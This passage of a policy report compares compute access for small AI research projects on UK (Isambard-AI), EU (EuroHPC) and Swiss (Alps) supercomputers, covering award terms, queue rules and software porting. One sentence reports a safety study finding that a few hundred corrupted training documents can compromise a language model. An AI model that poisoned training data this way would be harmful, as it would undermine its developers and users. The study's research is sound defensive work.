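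Dan Stanzione, who directs TACC, wants the center to create a single, coordinated service for NSF resources. If that means one application system for NAIRR and ACCESS, its effect on small projects will depend heavily on which programme's rules it adopts for them. The center also plans a user forum, where researchers could report how long they wait.

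## United Kingdom: three-month awards on the AI Research Resource

The AI Research Resource (AIRR), Britain's counterpart to the NAIRR pilot, gives researchers and companies free time on two national supercomputers. A university researcher can apply for a small award at any time and should get access in about a month, but the award lasts only three months.

The larger machine, Isambard-AI, opened in July 2025. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which pairs a CPU with an H100 GPU. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), part of the University of Bristol, runs it. The second machine was Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, which had 1,024 Intel GPUs. On 15 October 2026, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency, replaced Dawn in its open calls with Zenith, a new machine at Cambridge.

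### Four routes to an award

Of the four routes, Gateway and Rapid Access take applications all year. Innovator and AI Open Access had fixed deadlines in 2026 and have closed. UKRI publishes the Gateway terms in *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* and the Innovator terms in *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*. The AI Open Access terms are in the government's *AI open access call* (2026).

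| Route | GPU-hours | Term | Who can lead | Who assesses | Time to access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Staff of universities, companies, charities and public bodies | UKRI and government staff | About a month |
| Rapid Access | 20,000 | 3 months | Staff of small and medium-sized companies | UKRI and government staff | Two weeks at most |
| Innovator | 50,000–150,000 | 6 months | As for Gateway, but academics must be lecturers or equivalent | Other applicants | 31–56 days after the deadline, as first planned |
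| AI Open Access | 50,000–1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | As for Innovator | Other applicants | At least 38 days after the deadline |

Under the published criteria for Gateway, staff judge whether the project uses AI in a novel way, what it should produce and for whom, and how it supports government priorities. The criteria don't require applicants to justify the hours or list planned experiments.

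Gateway has become faster but more competitive. In November 2025, UKRI reviewed applications monthly, aimed to provide access within two months, and mainly asked whether a project was in scope and would benefit from the machine. It now makes awards every fortnight from a limited pool of hours. Staff sort applications into three tiers and start with the top one, where people who have never used AIRR get priority. If there aren't enough hours for everyone in a tier, UKRI chooses partly by lottery. Unsuccessful applicants have to apply again.

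A lottery has some merit for exploratory research, since reviewers can't reliably tell which of several sound ideas will work. But it makes planning harder, and the priority for newcomers puts a team applying for a second award at a disadvantage.

Rapid Access offers twice the hours in about half the time, but UKRI reserves it for companies developing AI products not yet on the market. A university laboratory would not qualify, though an interpretability start-up might.

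UKRI expected Innovator applicants to have already used a Gateway or Rapid Access award. If they had not, it treated the first month as a trial and held back the full award until the team had shown that its plan was feasible and could scale up. One suggested test was whether the project had used at least 10,000 GPU-hours, which takes 14 GPUs running continuously for a month. The researcher in the earlier example, at nine rounds a day, would use about 720 GPU-hours in that time. Like ALCC's early cuts, this test works against teams that start with small experiments.

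AI Open Access applicants reviewed up to five of one another's proposals, and UKRI rejected anyone who failed to submit reviews on time. It divided applicants into pools so that the scores they gave could not affect their own ranking. The call closed on 17 July 2026 and the first projects could start on 24 August, a wait less than a fifth as long as INCITE's. The call's budget of 8 million GPU-hours would cover 160 awards of the smallest size or five of the largest. Usage quotas could restrict a burst of experiments before a conference deadline, and UKRI can pause projects to make room for urgent national work.

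### Could interpretability or alignment research qualify?

The AI Open Access call was tied to the government's AI for Science strategy and had six priority areas. Five were fields of application: engineering biology, fusion energy, materials science, medical research and quantum technology. The sixth, "AI for scientific discovery", included developing new algorithms and software tools, so a team building a new interpretability method could have argued that its work qualified. The call doesn't mention interpretability, alignment or AI safety. Since reviewers scored how well each proposal matched a priority area, a study of how an existing language model works would have been a weaker candidate unless the applicants presented it as a tool for discovery.

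Most such projects would have been too small to qualify anyway. The minimum request was more than 80 times the computing that *Latent Introspection* used, and UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* required applicants to show that their progress depended on more computing.

Gateway is a much better fit. Its example topics include algorithms that resist adversarial attacks and "provide clear explanations for their decisions", and UKRI says the list isn't exhaustive. Alignment researchers applying to Gateway could also point to a government priority, since the UK AI Security Institute supports work in their field. Innovator suited both fields too, because it rewarded projects that could advance the understanding of AI itself. UKRI moved Innovator's topics into AI Open Access, under the heading "scientific discovery".

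The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* (2026) describes two safety research projects that the AI Security Institute ran on the machine. One, with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that a few hundred corrupted training documents were enough to compromise a language model. The other examined how depictions of AI in training data affect a model's later behaviour. The university doesn't say how the institute got access, so these projects don't show how an outside team would fare in an open call.

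### Running experiments on Isambard-AI

The planners wanted Isambard-AI to feel less like a traditional supercomputer. *Design Specifications for AI Research Resource (RR)*, a 2023 slide deck from the UK research council STFC, called for interactive as well as batch use, with access through notebooks and a web browser. BriCS now offers interactive command-line sessions, and notebooks through JupyterHub. But BriCS's *How Isambard works* explains that both go through Slurm, so a notebook user also has to wait if all the GPUs are in use.

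BriCS reserves some nodes for interactive work. BriCS's *Job scheduling* gives these limits:

| | Main queue | Interactive reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 1,320, with four GPUs each | A small separate pool |
| Longest run | 24 hours | 8 hours |
| Jobs per user | 256 running, 512 in all | 1 running, 1 waiting |
| Charge | Standard | 1.5 times standard |

An interactive job can use up to 16 GPUs. BriCS recommends the reservation for work that a normal queue wait would disrupt, such as debugging and "experimentation or exploratory analysis". Unlike the fast queues at NERSC and on DeltaAI, the reservation is clearly open to interpretability experiments that produce real results, as long as researchers don't run large volumes of batch work there.

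The main queue's 24-hour limit also favours short experiments. BriCS explains that long jobs occupy nodes in a way that makes backfill harder and lengthens everyone's wait. Long training runs must therefore be split, so ten days of training takes at least ten consecutive jobs, compared with five on Horizon. BriCS charges by the GPU, so a test on one GPU uses a quarter of a node-hour per hour, whereas Frontier would charge for the whole node.

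### What a student can do in three months

A doctoral student who used a Gateway award for the project in the earlier example, with half-hour experiments on eight GPUs, would have three months, or about 60 working days. UKRI requires the project lead to have a contract with the university that outlasts the project. Many British doctoral students receive a stipend instead of a salary, so a supervisor may have to apply and add the student to the team.

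The student then has to get the code running. Like DeltaAI, Isambard-AI has Arm processors, so it can't run compiled software, software environments or container images built for the x86 processors in most servers. A student who uses only Python and common libraries might need a few days to rebuild the environment, but one who relies on specialised compiled software could need a month.

BriCS's *Applying for Access* rules out general test access before an award and says that Gateway projects are meant to include porting and testing. If porting takes the first 20 working days, this is what remains:

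| Queue wait | Rounds in 60 days | Rounds in the remaining 40 days | GPU-hours used in those 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 540 | 360 | 1,440 |
| 90 minutes | 240 | 160 | 640 |
| Overnight | 60 | 40 | 160 |

The student loses a third of the rounds and, even with five-minute waits, uses only 14% of the 10,000 GPU-hours before the rest expire. Some of the surplus could cover interactive sessions. Holding eight GPUs for eight hours a day over 40 days uses 3,840 GPU-hours, including the 50% premium, and allows 320 rounds if each session starts promptly. The award would cover more than twice that many GPU-hours, but the student has no more days in which to use them.

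UKRI is more willing to add compute hours to a project than to extend it. A team that has used over 90% of its award can request a one-off top-up of 50% if enough of the three months remains to use it. UKRI considers extensions only in exceptional circumstances, and a porting delay may not count, since the award is supposed to cover porting. BriCS staff can see when a project is struggling but are not allowed to add hours or move the end date, so they refer the project lead to UKRI.

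A team also can't postpone the start once it has an award. Applicants can name a preferred date up to a month after applying, but UKRI doesn't promise to honour it. A student with exams or teaching in the first few weeks loses that time as well.

A three-month award covers about three quarters of the median project length that Hao and colleagues found, and the two months left after porting cover about half. ACCESS Explore awards and dynamic access in France both last at least a year.

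UKRI sets no limit on Gateway applications, so the student can apply for another award, though each application must stand alone. Applying at the end of the second month might avoid a gap, and the code would already run on Arm. But the student would no longer get priority as a newcomer. BriCS doesn't back up its storage, so the student should copy important results elsewhere before the first award ends.

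Preparing the software in advance would save more time. Isambard 3, a separate Bristol machine, has the same family of Arm processors, though most of its nodes have no GPUs. The universities of Bath, Bristol, Cardiff and Exeter can give their own researchers time on it. Students elsewhere could rent an Arm server. Choosing Zenith may not avoid the problem, because AMD helped to build it and code written for Nvidia's GPUs may need changes.

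Short awards make room for new projects sooner, because UKRI decides how many to admit partly by looking at the ones already running. They also discourage people from holding on to hours they don't need. But spreading the student's 10,000 GPU-hours over six months would hardly strain the machine. UKRI would have to plan further ahead, but it could still reclaim hours from teams that never started.

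### Demand and the evidence so far

Alam (2026), in *AIRRPORT*, counted about 900 projects and 2,000 users on the application portal between July 2025 and late February 2026. That is roughly two users per project, which suggests many teams are small. The University of Bristol reported that close to 4,000 people had used Isambard-AI by the machine's first anniversary.

Alam, the chief technology officer at BriCS, says the aim is to get from idea to access in "days to weeks". Rapid Access meets that aim if UKRI keeps to its two-week limit, while Gateway's estimate of a month only just fits. UKRI doesn't appear to publish how long decisions actually take or what share of applicants succeed, so outsiders can't check the estimates or judge the odds in the lottery.

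The University of Bristol says every call for time on Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed, but *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that a government-commissioned evaluation by the consultancy London Economics found enough capacity to meet demand in the early phase, though demand was starting to reach the limit. Both could be true, because UKRI caps the hours available in each call and can turn applicants away while the machine has spare capacity.

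That spare capacity has since shrunk. Olson (2026) reports in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* that Isambard-AI runs at more than 90% of capacity, with a small buffer to prevent long queues. The buffer should help short experiments. But BriCS does not seem to publish queue waits as ACCESS does, so a student can't tell in advance which row of the table above to expect.

Users seem mostly satisfied. The London Economics evaluation, which counted 414 projects at 43 universities, found that the vast majority of users thought the benefits outweighed the effort of getting access. In a May 2026 survey that Olson cites, 87% said they were doing work they couldn't have done without the free computing time. Rejected applicants would probably have been less positive. Neither account mentions a question about the three-month term, and British users don't appear to have published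 anything like the French laboratories' guides, which recorded where the delays occurred.

By November 2026, the government's *AI Research Resource* page listed only two routes, Gateway and Rapid Access. Until UKRI opens another large call, a university team has no listed route to a single award of more than 10,000 GPU-hours, or 15,000 with the top-up. The government has promised to expand AIRR's capacity twentyfold by 2030, and in July 2026 it was seeking a site for another machine. Extra capacity should improve an applicant's chances, but the student in the example would still need UKRI to lengthen the award term.

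## European Union: the AI access modes of EuroHPC

Like Britain, the European Union reserves the fastest route to its supercomputers for companies, but it does so on a larger scale. A start-up can get time on an EU supercomputer within days, while a university team with the same experiment may wait three months.

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is an EU body, founded in 2018, that buys supercomputers jointly with European countries and awards free time on them. National centres run the machines. According to its *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, EuroHPC controls between 35% and 50% of the time on each one. Its *AI Factories Update* counts 30,324 GPUs in 7,869 nodes across eight machines, including LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy. A newer machine, JUPITER in Germany, adds about 24,000 GPUs.

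### The older routes

EuroHPC has four general routes, which serve simulations as well as AI. IT4Innovations' *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers*, from the Czech national supercomputing centre, gives the terms:

| Route | Purpose | Node-hours | Term | Deadlines | Wait after the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Testing code and how it scales | 200–2,500 | 2–3 months | Monthly | 2 weeks |
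| Development | Developing code and algorithms | 800–4,500 | 6–12 months | Monthly | 2 weeks |
| Regular | Large research projects | 20,000–1.8 million | 12 months | Twice a year | 4 months |
| Extreme Scale | The largest projects | 100,000–3 million | 12 months | Twice a year | 6 months |

Benchmark and Development proposals only have to pass a technical check. A committee of scientists and engineers also ranks proposals for Regular access, much as INCITE's panels do. Extreme Scale proposals go through a similar scientific review.

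The board decisions listed in EuroHPC JU's *Documents* suggest that the longer estimates are roughly right. EuroHPC published its approval of a round of Regular projects on 27 July 2026, just under four months after their presumed deadline of 30 March. The equivalent decision for Extreme Scale appeared on 17 November, about six and a half months after the spring deadline.

### The AI routes

In 2024 the EU changed EuroHPC's founding law to add AI to its work. The amendment (Council of the EU, 2024) allowed EuroHPC to create a new access mode for "the AI startup ecosystem and the research and innovation ecosystem". EuroHPC then set up AI factories, which combine supercomputers suited to AI with training and technical support. In April 2025 it opened four AI access routes, three for industry and one for science.

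| Route | For | Size of award | Term | Deadlines | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Companies new to supercomputing or with small needs | 5,000 GPU-hours | 1–3 months | None | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Companies with some experience | 10,000–50,000 GPU-hours | 1–3 months | None | 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Companies with large AI projects | 50,000–2.4 million GPU-hours | 3, 6 or 12 months | Two a month | About 2 weeks after the deadline |
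| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Mainly universities, research institutes and public bodies | 20,000–90,000 node-hours | 6 months | Six in 2026 | About a month after the deadline |

Playground's 5,000 GPU-hours would be enough for the researcher in the earlier example, who needs 2,160 for nine rounds a day, or 4,800 to hold eight GPUs all day for 60 working days. But university researchers can't apply. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* directs academic and public-sector users to the science route, although it also describes Playground as suitable for "new or entry level users".

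The smallest science award is 20,000 node-hours, or about 77,000 GPU-hours at the average of just under four GPUs per node. That is 36 times what the example needs.

The industrial access routes are free only for small and medium-sized AI companies, including start-ups, according to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*. Other firms, including large companies, can pay for what they use.

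### How EuroHPC shortened the wait for companies

A Playground applicant fills in a short template explaining why the project is relevant. Staff check that the company is eligible and the work technically feasible, and they take applications in the order they arrive. Applicants don't compete, so nobody has to batch proposals, find scientific reviewers or agree on a ranking. Fast Lane works the same way, and EuroHPC JU promises approval within four working days in *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*.

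A standing industrial group evaluates Large Scale applications competitively twice a month, judging only innovation and impact. A company asking for 2.4 million GPU-hours can therefore expect a decision in about half the time a university waits after its deadline for a decision on a much smaller award.

The science route also uses first come, first served, so that rule does not explain the whole difference. Technical staff and outside experts review every proposal for excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation, and EuroHPC then makes awards in order of arrival. The delay comes from the expert review and the wait for a deadline. The usual argument for common deadlines is weaker here because a proposal's place in line depends on when it arrived.

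If a start-up and a university team had both applied on 1 July 2026, the day after a science deadline, the start-up could have had a decision by 3 July. Experts would not have begun to review the university team's proposal until the next deadline, 1 September, and the team might not have got access until 1 October. That 92-day wait is three quarters of the length of the median project that Hao and colleagues surveyed. A team that applied just before a deadline would have waited about a month.

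Fast access has drawbacks for companies as well. Because nobody ranks the applications, an early applicant with an ordinary idea can take computing time that someone with a better idea would have used a week later. EuroHPC also warns that some parts of its machines may be unavailable because of high demand, and advises applicants to choose another. Leonardo has Nvidia GPUs and LUMI has AMD ones, so a team that switches between them may have to adapt its software.

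The deadlines EuroHPC sets itself also cover only part of the admission delay. In a press release, EuroHPC JU (2025) said that Playground and Fast Lane projects could start running within a few days, but gave no measured times. Companies still have to get an account, and their jobs then join the queue at the centre that runs the machine.

### The rules of the science route

Awards through the science route last six months under the current call (EuroHPC JU, 2025), which still gave that length in early December 2026. Slides by Pelegrin (2026), from June 2026, and undated slides in EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* give 12 months instead. That figure probably comes from an earlier EuroHPC JU call for "AI and Data-Intensive Applications", which offered one-year awards.

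Descriptions also differ on whether applicants need EU funding. The call is open to all scientific users, "whether funded or not by national or European programmes", and only companies must be taking part in an EU-funded research project. But IT4Innovations says the route is for projects funded through EU programmes, and LUMI says it is mainly for publicly funded research.

EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) lets applications from EU-funded research projects skip the evaluation and gives them priority. A university group without such a grant can apply, but others may already have taken the time on the machine it wants.

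The science route has one advantage over Playground and Fast Lane. The median project in Hao and colleagues' survey would fit within the science route's six months but not within the three months allowed by the other two.

### Options for a university group and a non-profit

A university interpretability group is eligible for the science route, and its subject should fit, since the call supports research that relies on AI models and lists ethical AI and large language models among its areas of interest. This makes the call less restrictive than Argonne's APEX programme.

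The size of the awards is a bigger problem. Even the smallest may be far more than such a group needs, and a request that large would be hard to defend to reviewers who score the quality of implementation. IT4Innovations also tells applicants facing peer review to justify their requests with scientific milestones. A group training sparse autoencoders on several large models could set these more easily than one running half-hour tests and using each result to choose the next step.

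Development access, one of the older routes, may suit such a group better. The smallest award is 800 node-hours, or roughly 3,000 GPU-hours on a GPU machine, and lasts at least six months. Applicants need only show that the work is technically feasible. Deadlines are monthly and decisions take two weeks, so applicants wait between two and about six and a half weeks.

EuroHPC treats Development access as preparation for larger projects. A group building a new interpretability method has a good claim to this access because it is developing an algorithm. A group using existing methods to study a model has a weaker claim, even though the two groups may run very similar experiments.

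A non-profit safety organisation has fewer options than a start-up but roughly the same ones as a university. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* restrict the industrial routes to applicants from industry and open the science route to research institutes. EuroHPC's general rules allow any European organisation, including private research institutions, to apply for open science access as long as it makes the results openly available. A non-profit that runs its own experiments and publishes them should qualify for the science route and for Development access, but one that mainly does advocacy probably would not. The rules don't specify whether a non-profit that sells services, such as testing models for companies, could count as industry.

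Eligibility also depends on where the applicant is based. British organisations can apply to use at least the machines that the EU funded under its Horizon 2020 research programme. The United States is not on the list of eligible countries, so an American non-profit would need a European partner to apply.

An interpretability start-up in an eligible country could run the same experiments through Playground, so a researcher's employer can determine whether they wait two days or three months.

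### Machine time and demand

In June 2025, EuroHPC's policy allowed up to 30% of its time for industrial AI and up to 25% for AI in science. EuroHPC controls only part of each machine, so these ceilings amount to between 10.5% and 15% of a whole machine for industrial AI and between about 9% and 12.5% for AI in science. The two ceilings are close, so universities are not much worse off in total machine time, but they lack a quick way to get a small amount of it.

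There is little public evidence on how the new routes are working. EuroHPC reports that since December 2021 it has awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects, an average of about 62,000 each. *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking* (Wood, 2025) gave the same totals in autumn 2025. Neither source separates the AI routes from the others or gives the number of rejected applications or unused hours. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether Playground has spare capacity that universities could use.

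The limited evidence on how heavily the machines are used is mixed. EuroHPC's warning about unavailable machines implies that some are full. Lemke and Schneider (2025), in *The European Union's AI Factories*, warn that factories in regions with few AI experts could be underused, but this was a prediction based on where the factories are and who runs them.

Changes in 2026 mostly concern larger projects. A new EU regulation, published in EUR-Lex, extended EuroHPC's mandate to AI gigafactories, which Pelegrin describes as having more than 100,000 advanced AI processors. The winners of a competition for companies building very large models could get up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*. Universities could take part only as partners of a company.

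In November 2026, EuroHPC's board also chose a supplier for a new peer-review platform and approved a tender for an "industrial grade" supercomputer. The platform might shorten the month-long review, and a separate machine for industry might free up time on the others, but EuroHPC has not announced that it expects either effect.

### The case for favouring companies

According to its slides, EuroHPC designed the access modes to "prioritise AI innovators", meaning start-ups, growing companies and small firms, and to keep paperwork to a minimum. The EU wants more commercial AI, and its companies have far less computing of their own than the large American laboratories. Academics have used public supercomputers for decades and may also have a quick national route, such as France's dynamic access. A start-up that has never written a research proposal may not apply if the process takes months,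 and Lemke and Schneider point out that some companies would rather pay a cloud provider than apply and wait.

That last argument holds only in countries that have such a route, and part of EuroHPC's purpose is to serve researchers throughout Europe. The 2024 change to the law named both start-ups and the research community, but EuroHPC gave the fast routes only to start-ups.

Lemke and Schneider's findings weaken the case further. They examined the first 13 AI factories and concluded that the factories are well placed to support research but unlikely to boost commercial AI on a large scale. They expect companies to use the machines mainly for prototypes, testing ideas and fine-tuning existing models. They want EuroHPC to be more flexible towards companies and don't propose taking anything away from them. But a university interpretability group would also use 5,000 GPU-hours to test ideas,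 and the technical check would be no harder.

Opening Playground to universities would take little machine time per project. The smallest science award contains enough hours for 15 Playground awards. The greater risk is too many applicants, because Playground has no ranking or deadline and could run out of hours quickly if every doctoral student in Europe could use it. EuroHPC could limit that risk by giving academics a separate pool with a fixed number of hours each month, much as UKRI does for Gateway. Some applicants would then have to try again the following month, but many of them already wait longer than that for an answer.

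## Switzerland: a separate machine learning platform on the Alps supercomputer

A researcher who has an award and reaches the front of the queue can still lose days because the software won't run. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano has tried to reduce that delay by giving AI researchers a separate platform on Alps, a supercomputer that also serves weather forecasters and other scientists who run simulations. Alps has 10,752 GH200 chips, the same type as in Isambard-AI, with four to a node.

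### Seven difficulties

AI researchers began using Alps in 2023, before CSCS had finished installing it. Schuppli, Mujkanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX*, list seven difficulties that followed:

1. Many newcomers had never used a batch scheduler and didn't know how to get good performance from the GPUs.
2. Projects needed more than training runs. They also needed programs that run continuously, such as experiment trackers, which batch schedulers handle badly.
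3. Each team worked out for itself how to deal with interruptions and unexplained slowdowns.
4. Researchers wanted to move their work between Alps and other machines.
5. The storage coped well with long, continuous reads but less well with the many small, random reads common in machine learning.
6. CSCS had fewer staff and less money than the leading commercial centres.
7. AI work brought new risks to security and confidentiality.

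The list omits proposals and queue waits, perhaps because CSCS staff compiled it. They drew on early contact with users and on their own development work, and acknowledge that they had no systematic way to assess users' needs.

### One machine, several clusters

CSCS divides Alps into what it calls versatile software-defined clusters, or vClusters. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes three layers of software. The first starts each node with a minimal operating system and assigns it to a group. The second installs the settings and background programs the group needs. The third adds the tools researchers use directly, such as the Slurm scheduler. To move a node from one community's cluster to another's, staff change its label and reconfigure it, without touching the hardware. In April 2026 they still did this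 by hand.

A separate cluster lets CSCS change queue rules, time limits and software for AI researchers without changing them for weather forecasters, though separation alone does not shorten a round. Staff can also add nodes when AI demand rises, which should shorten queue waits on that cluster but leaves fewer nodes for everyone else.

The main AI cluster, Clariden, had about 1,200 nodes in August 2026. CSCS's *Clariden* gives these rules for its main queues:

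| Queue | Nodes per job | Longest run | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debug | 1–4 | 1.5 node-hours in total | One job running and one waiting per user |
| Normal | 1–128 | 12 hours | High-priority jobs cannot stop it |
| Preemptable | 1–128 | 24 hours | More nodes, but high-priority jobs can stop it |
| High priority | More than 128 | 3 days | Selected projects only |

The half-hour experiment on eight GPUs uses two nodes, or one node-hour in total, so it fits in the debug queue. That queue has higher priority than the normal queue and a few nodes of its own. But CSCS allows only debugging and testing there, and it monitors use and reports violations. Short runs that produce research results therefore don't qualify, which is the same problem researchers face on Perlmutter and DeltaAI.

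Researchers could also use the normal queue, where a 12-hour job could hold two nodes for a ten-hour working day. They would wait in the queue once, instead of the three times that NERSC's four-hour sessions would require. CSCS doesn't appear to publish queue wait times, but a sample status listing shows 65 of 1,359 nodes idle, enough for 32 two-node jobs unless the scheduler is reserving them for a larger job.

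### The time it takes to change software

AI researchers often work with containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs. On Alps, a researcher writes a short text file that names a container and the folders to attach to it, then gives the file's name when submitting a job. As the container starts, CSCS's tools add the machine's GPU and network libraries so the job runs at full speed. The researcher can keep extra Python packages in an attached folder instead of rebuilding the container to add them.

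This shortens the set-up before the first job. It also saves time between rounds, because researchers can install new libraries without waiting for staff. The same file works for live debugging, so researchers don't have to maintain separate environments for testing and longer runs.

Alps, like Isambard-AI, uses Arm processors, so someone still has to build an Arm version of each container. *Beyond Pre-Training* (Conciatore, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that CSCS staff gave up on an Nvidia package for running one large model because Nvidia offered no Arm version.

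Complicated containers can also take a long time to build. Coles and colleagues report that when researchers used reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs) on Alps, a single build could take eight to ten hours. The team had to try many combinations of libraries and unreleased fixes before finding a stable one. In response, CSCS automated building and testing.

For the researcher in the earlier example, a ten-hour build takes a whole working day, or nine rounds at the shortest queue wait. Ten such builds in 60 days would reduce the total from 540 rounds to 450. A successful overnight build uses no working time, but if it fails, the researcher finds out in the morning and may lose the day. Most interpretability experiments need much simpler software than this, and changing only the experiment's own code doesn't require a rebuild.

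### Node checks, monitoring and services

A single faulty node can slow or stop a job that runs on a thousand nodes. CSCS therefore designed optional checks that run on the assigned nodes just before the job starts. The researcher chooses the tests and the acceptable results, such as a maximum GPU temperature or a minimum network speed. If a node fails a test, the job can stop at once or continue without that node. This saves the time a researcher would lose by discovering the fault hours later and queueing again. Schuppli and colleagues intended the checks for large jobs, because they would take up too much of a small experiment's run time.

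Monitoring shortens the analysis part of a round. If a run is slow, the researcher needs to know whether the cause is the code, the network or an overheating GPU. CSCS collects measurements from across Alps and has been building tools that show them for each job. It has also developed a simple score for how heavily a job loads its GPUs, because the usual "utilisation" figure can be high even when a GPU is doing little work. These tools help most with long runs on many nodes, but researchers could also use the score to find out that a small experiment needs fewer GPUs.

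The service layer could remove the queue wait for some experiments. Slurm limits how long each job can run, so a model that has to answer requests all day needs a chain of replacement jobs. CSCS instead runs such services with Kubernetes, software that keeps programs running and restarts them when they fail. Ordinary servers run the web pages and databases, and about a dozen of the more than 2,500 Alps nodes run the models.

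Researchers who need only a model's answers can send requests to a model that is already loaded. The larger Swiss Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters, began answering most requests within half a second. This service, like commercial ones, can't support experiments on activations. CSCS's "self-managed sandboxes" are better suited to these experiments because each project can install its own software and use GPUs. An interpretability team could in principle keep a model loaded there with its own tools. Conciatore and colleagues mention only other uses so far, such as coding assistants.

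CSCS had put only some of these ideas into service by 2026:

| Component | Spring 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Containers defined in a short file | In service | In service, and running on newer container software, Podman, by August |
| Node checks | Proposed | An early version in use, with a shared service still in development in April |
| GPU load score | Early tool for Nvidia GPUs | Prototypes in April |
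| Job-by-job monitoring | Data collection in service, web display at trial stage | More tools in development in April |
| Model service | Proposed | In service since September 2025 |
| Self-managed sandboxes | Proposed | Pilot users in April |
| Simplified fine-tuning | Not yet planned in detail | Exploratory in April |

The service layer also has drawbacks. Its nodes sit idle when few people send requests, which CSCS acknowledges conflicts with keeping a supercomputer busy. CSCS is exploring ways to lend nodes to the service when demand for it is high and take them back afterwards. Kubernetes is also still much worse than Slurm for training across nodes. In a small test on two nodes, the same training run took 81 seconds under Slurm and 1,165 seconds in the fastest Kubernetes set-up, which could not yet make full use of the network. CSCS therefore plans to keep running fine-tuning jobs on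 Slurm, even when researchers start them from a simplified web service.

### How the Swiss AI Initiative awards time

Much of the AI time on Alps goes through the Swiss AI Initiative, a research programme run by the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL. CSCS gave it more than 10 million GPU-hours when it began in December 2023, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *4th Large Project Call*. Scientific leads direct ten areas, five on models for particular fields and five on the foundations of large models, according to EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative*.

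This kind of block award is close to the NSF workshop's suggestion to approve research themes instead of single projects. The leads can presumably redirect computing time as results come in, without competing again for each study. The drawback is that researchers outside the core programme depend on its open calls.

The Swiss AI Initiative's *Compute Grants & Calls for Collaboration* offers 10 to 20 million GPU-hours for 2026 through two kinds of call:

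| | Small projects | Large projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | Up to 32,000 | More than 500,000 |
| Term | 6 months | 1 year |
| Review | Monthly | Twice a year |

A small award is almost 15 times the 2,160 GPU-hours in the earlier example, and its six-month term is longer than the median project that Hao and colleagues surveyed. At least one participant must belong to a Swiss academic institution. The initiative doesn't specify how soon after the monthly review a team can start.

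Researchers can also apply directly to CSCS for exploratory work. Swissnex's *Open Call* describes awards of up to 8,000 node-hours for up to a year. On four-GPU nodes, that is the same 32,000 GPU-hours with twice as long to use them.

Large projects must meet stricter requirements. In the spring 2025 round, applicants wrote a research plan of at most five pages, and those with large requests had to show results from smaller runs on Alps's own chips. Proposals were due on 31 March and projects could start on 8 May, 38 days later. In its *Call for Large Grants*, the Swiss AI Initiative also expected teams to use two thirds of their computing time in the first six months. This schedule suits teams that are ready to train a model, but not those that need months of small experiments to decide what to train.

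For the autumn 2026 round, two CSCS reviewers assess each project's readiness, efficiency and budget, while outside scientists judge its merit. The EPFL AI Center lists AI safety among the round's topics, so alignment researchers don't have to present their work as something else. Neither of the two published size ranges covers projects between 32,000 and 500,000 GPU-hours. The 2025 call accepted large-project applications below 500,000 GPU-hours, but it's not clear that the current one does.

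### Training the Apertus models

Alps proved well suited to training Apertus, a pair of language models that the initiative released in September 2025. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that the main run for the larger model used about 6 million GPU-hours. It ran on 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs at a time, or up to 38% of the GH200 chips in Alps. The GPUs had to exchange results constantly, which supercomputer networks are designed to handle. At the largest scale, the run kept about 80% of the efficiency of a small one.

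For the training run, CSCS extended the time limit to 48 hours, created a separate queue with spare nodes and gave the team special priority. Each job submitted the next one, and Slurm sent it a signal a few minutes before the time limit so that it could save a checkpoint. The team expected a hardware failure every few hours, so it also saved a checkpoint every 250 training steps, which balanced the time spent saving against the work lost in a failure.

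Most of the trouble came from the machine and its software, not the model:

- Other users' jobs slowed the shared disks, so the team moved its training data to flash storage.
- A fault in the Linux kernel crashed nodes. Linux developers had published a fix in 2022, but the newest version that CSCS had approved for Alps still contained the fault.
- Cached files filled up GPU memory. CSCS made Slurm check that at least 90% of the memory was available before giving a node to a job.
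- An Nvidia library sometimes crashed as jobs started. The fault was hard to reproduce in tests but almost certain to stop a job at full scale.

Small tests can easily miss such faults. In the later reinforcement learning work, two programs on the same node occasionally chose the same network port. The chance of a clash rose from about 0.6% at small scale to 78% on 256 nodes.

Throughput became steady once CSCS had fixed the main problems. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that the training could be repeated in about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or 8.8 million GPU-hours, with about a third of that time allowed for failures and other overheads.

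The team could also change its plans. It had intended to train on 9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) but continued to 15 trillion. It tried a less precise number format, which made training 26% faster, but went back to the old one when the model's error rose sharply after about 300 billion tokens. At the reported speeds, that failed trial took roughly 90,000 GPU-hours, more than 40 times what the researcher in the earlier example needs for a whole project.

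Even this team ran short of time for experiments. It suspected it had set the larger model's learning rate too low, but the schedule was too tight to test more values at scale. A storm had interrupted the lake-water cooling, and other priority projects needed the machine. At times CSCS moved extra nodes to Apertus to meet deadlines, and at other times it could guarantee only enough nodes for training to continue.

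The team published the training code, scripts for recreating the training data and intermediate versions of the models, all of which smaller projects can use. Interpretability researchers, for example, can study how a mechanism developed during training without having to train a model.

### What CSCS cannot support

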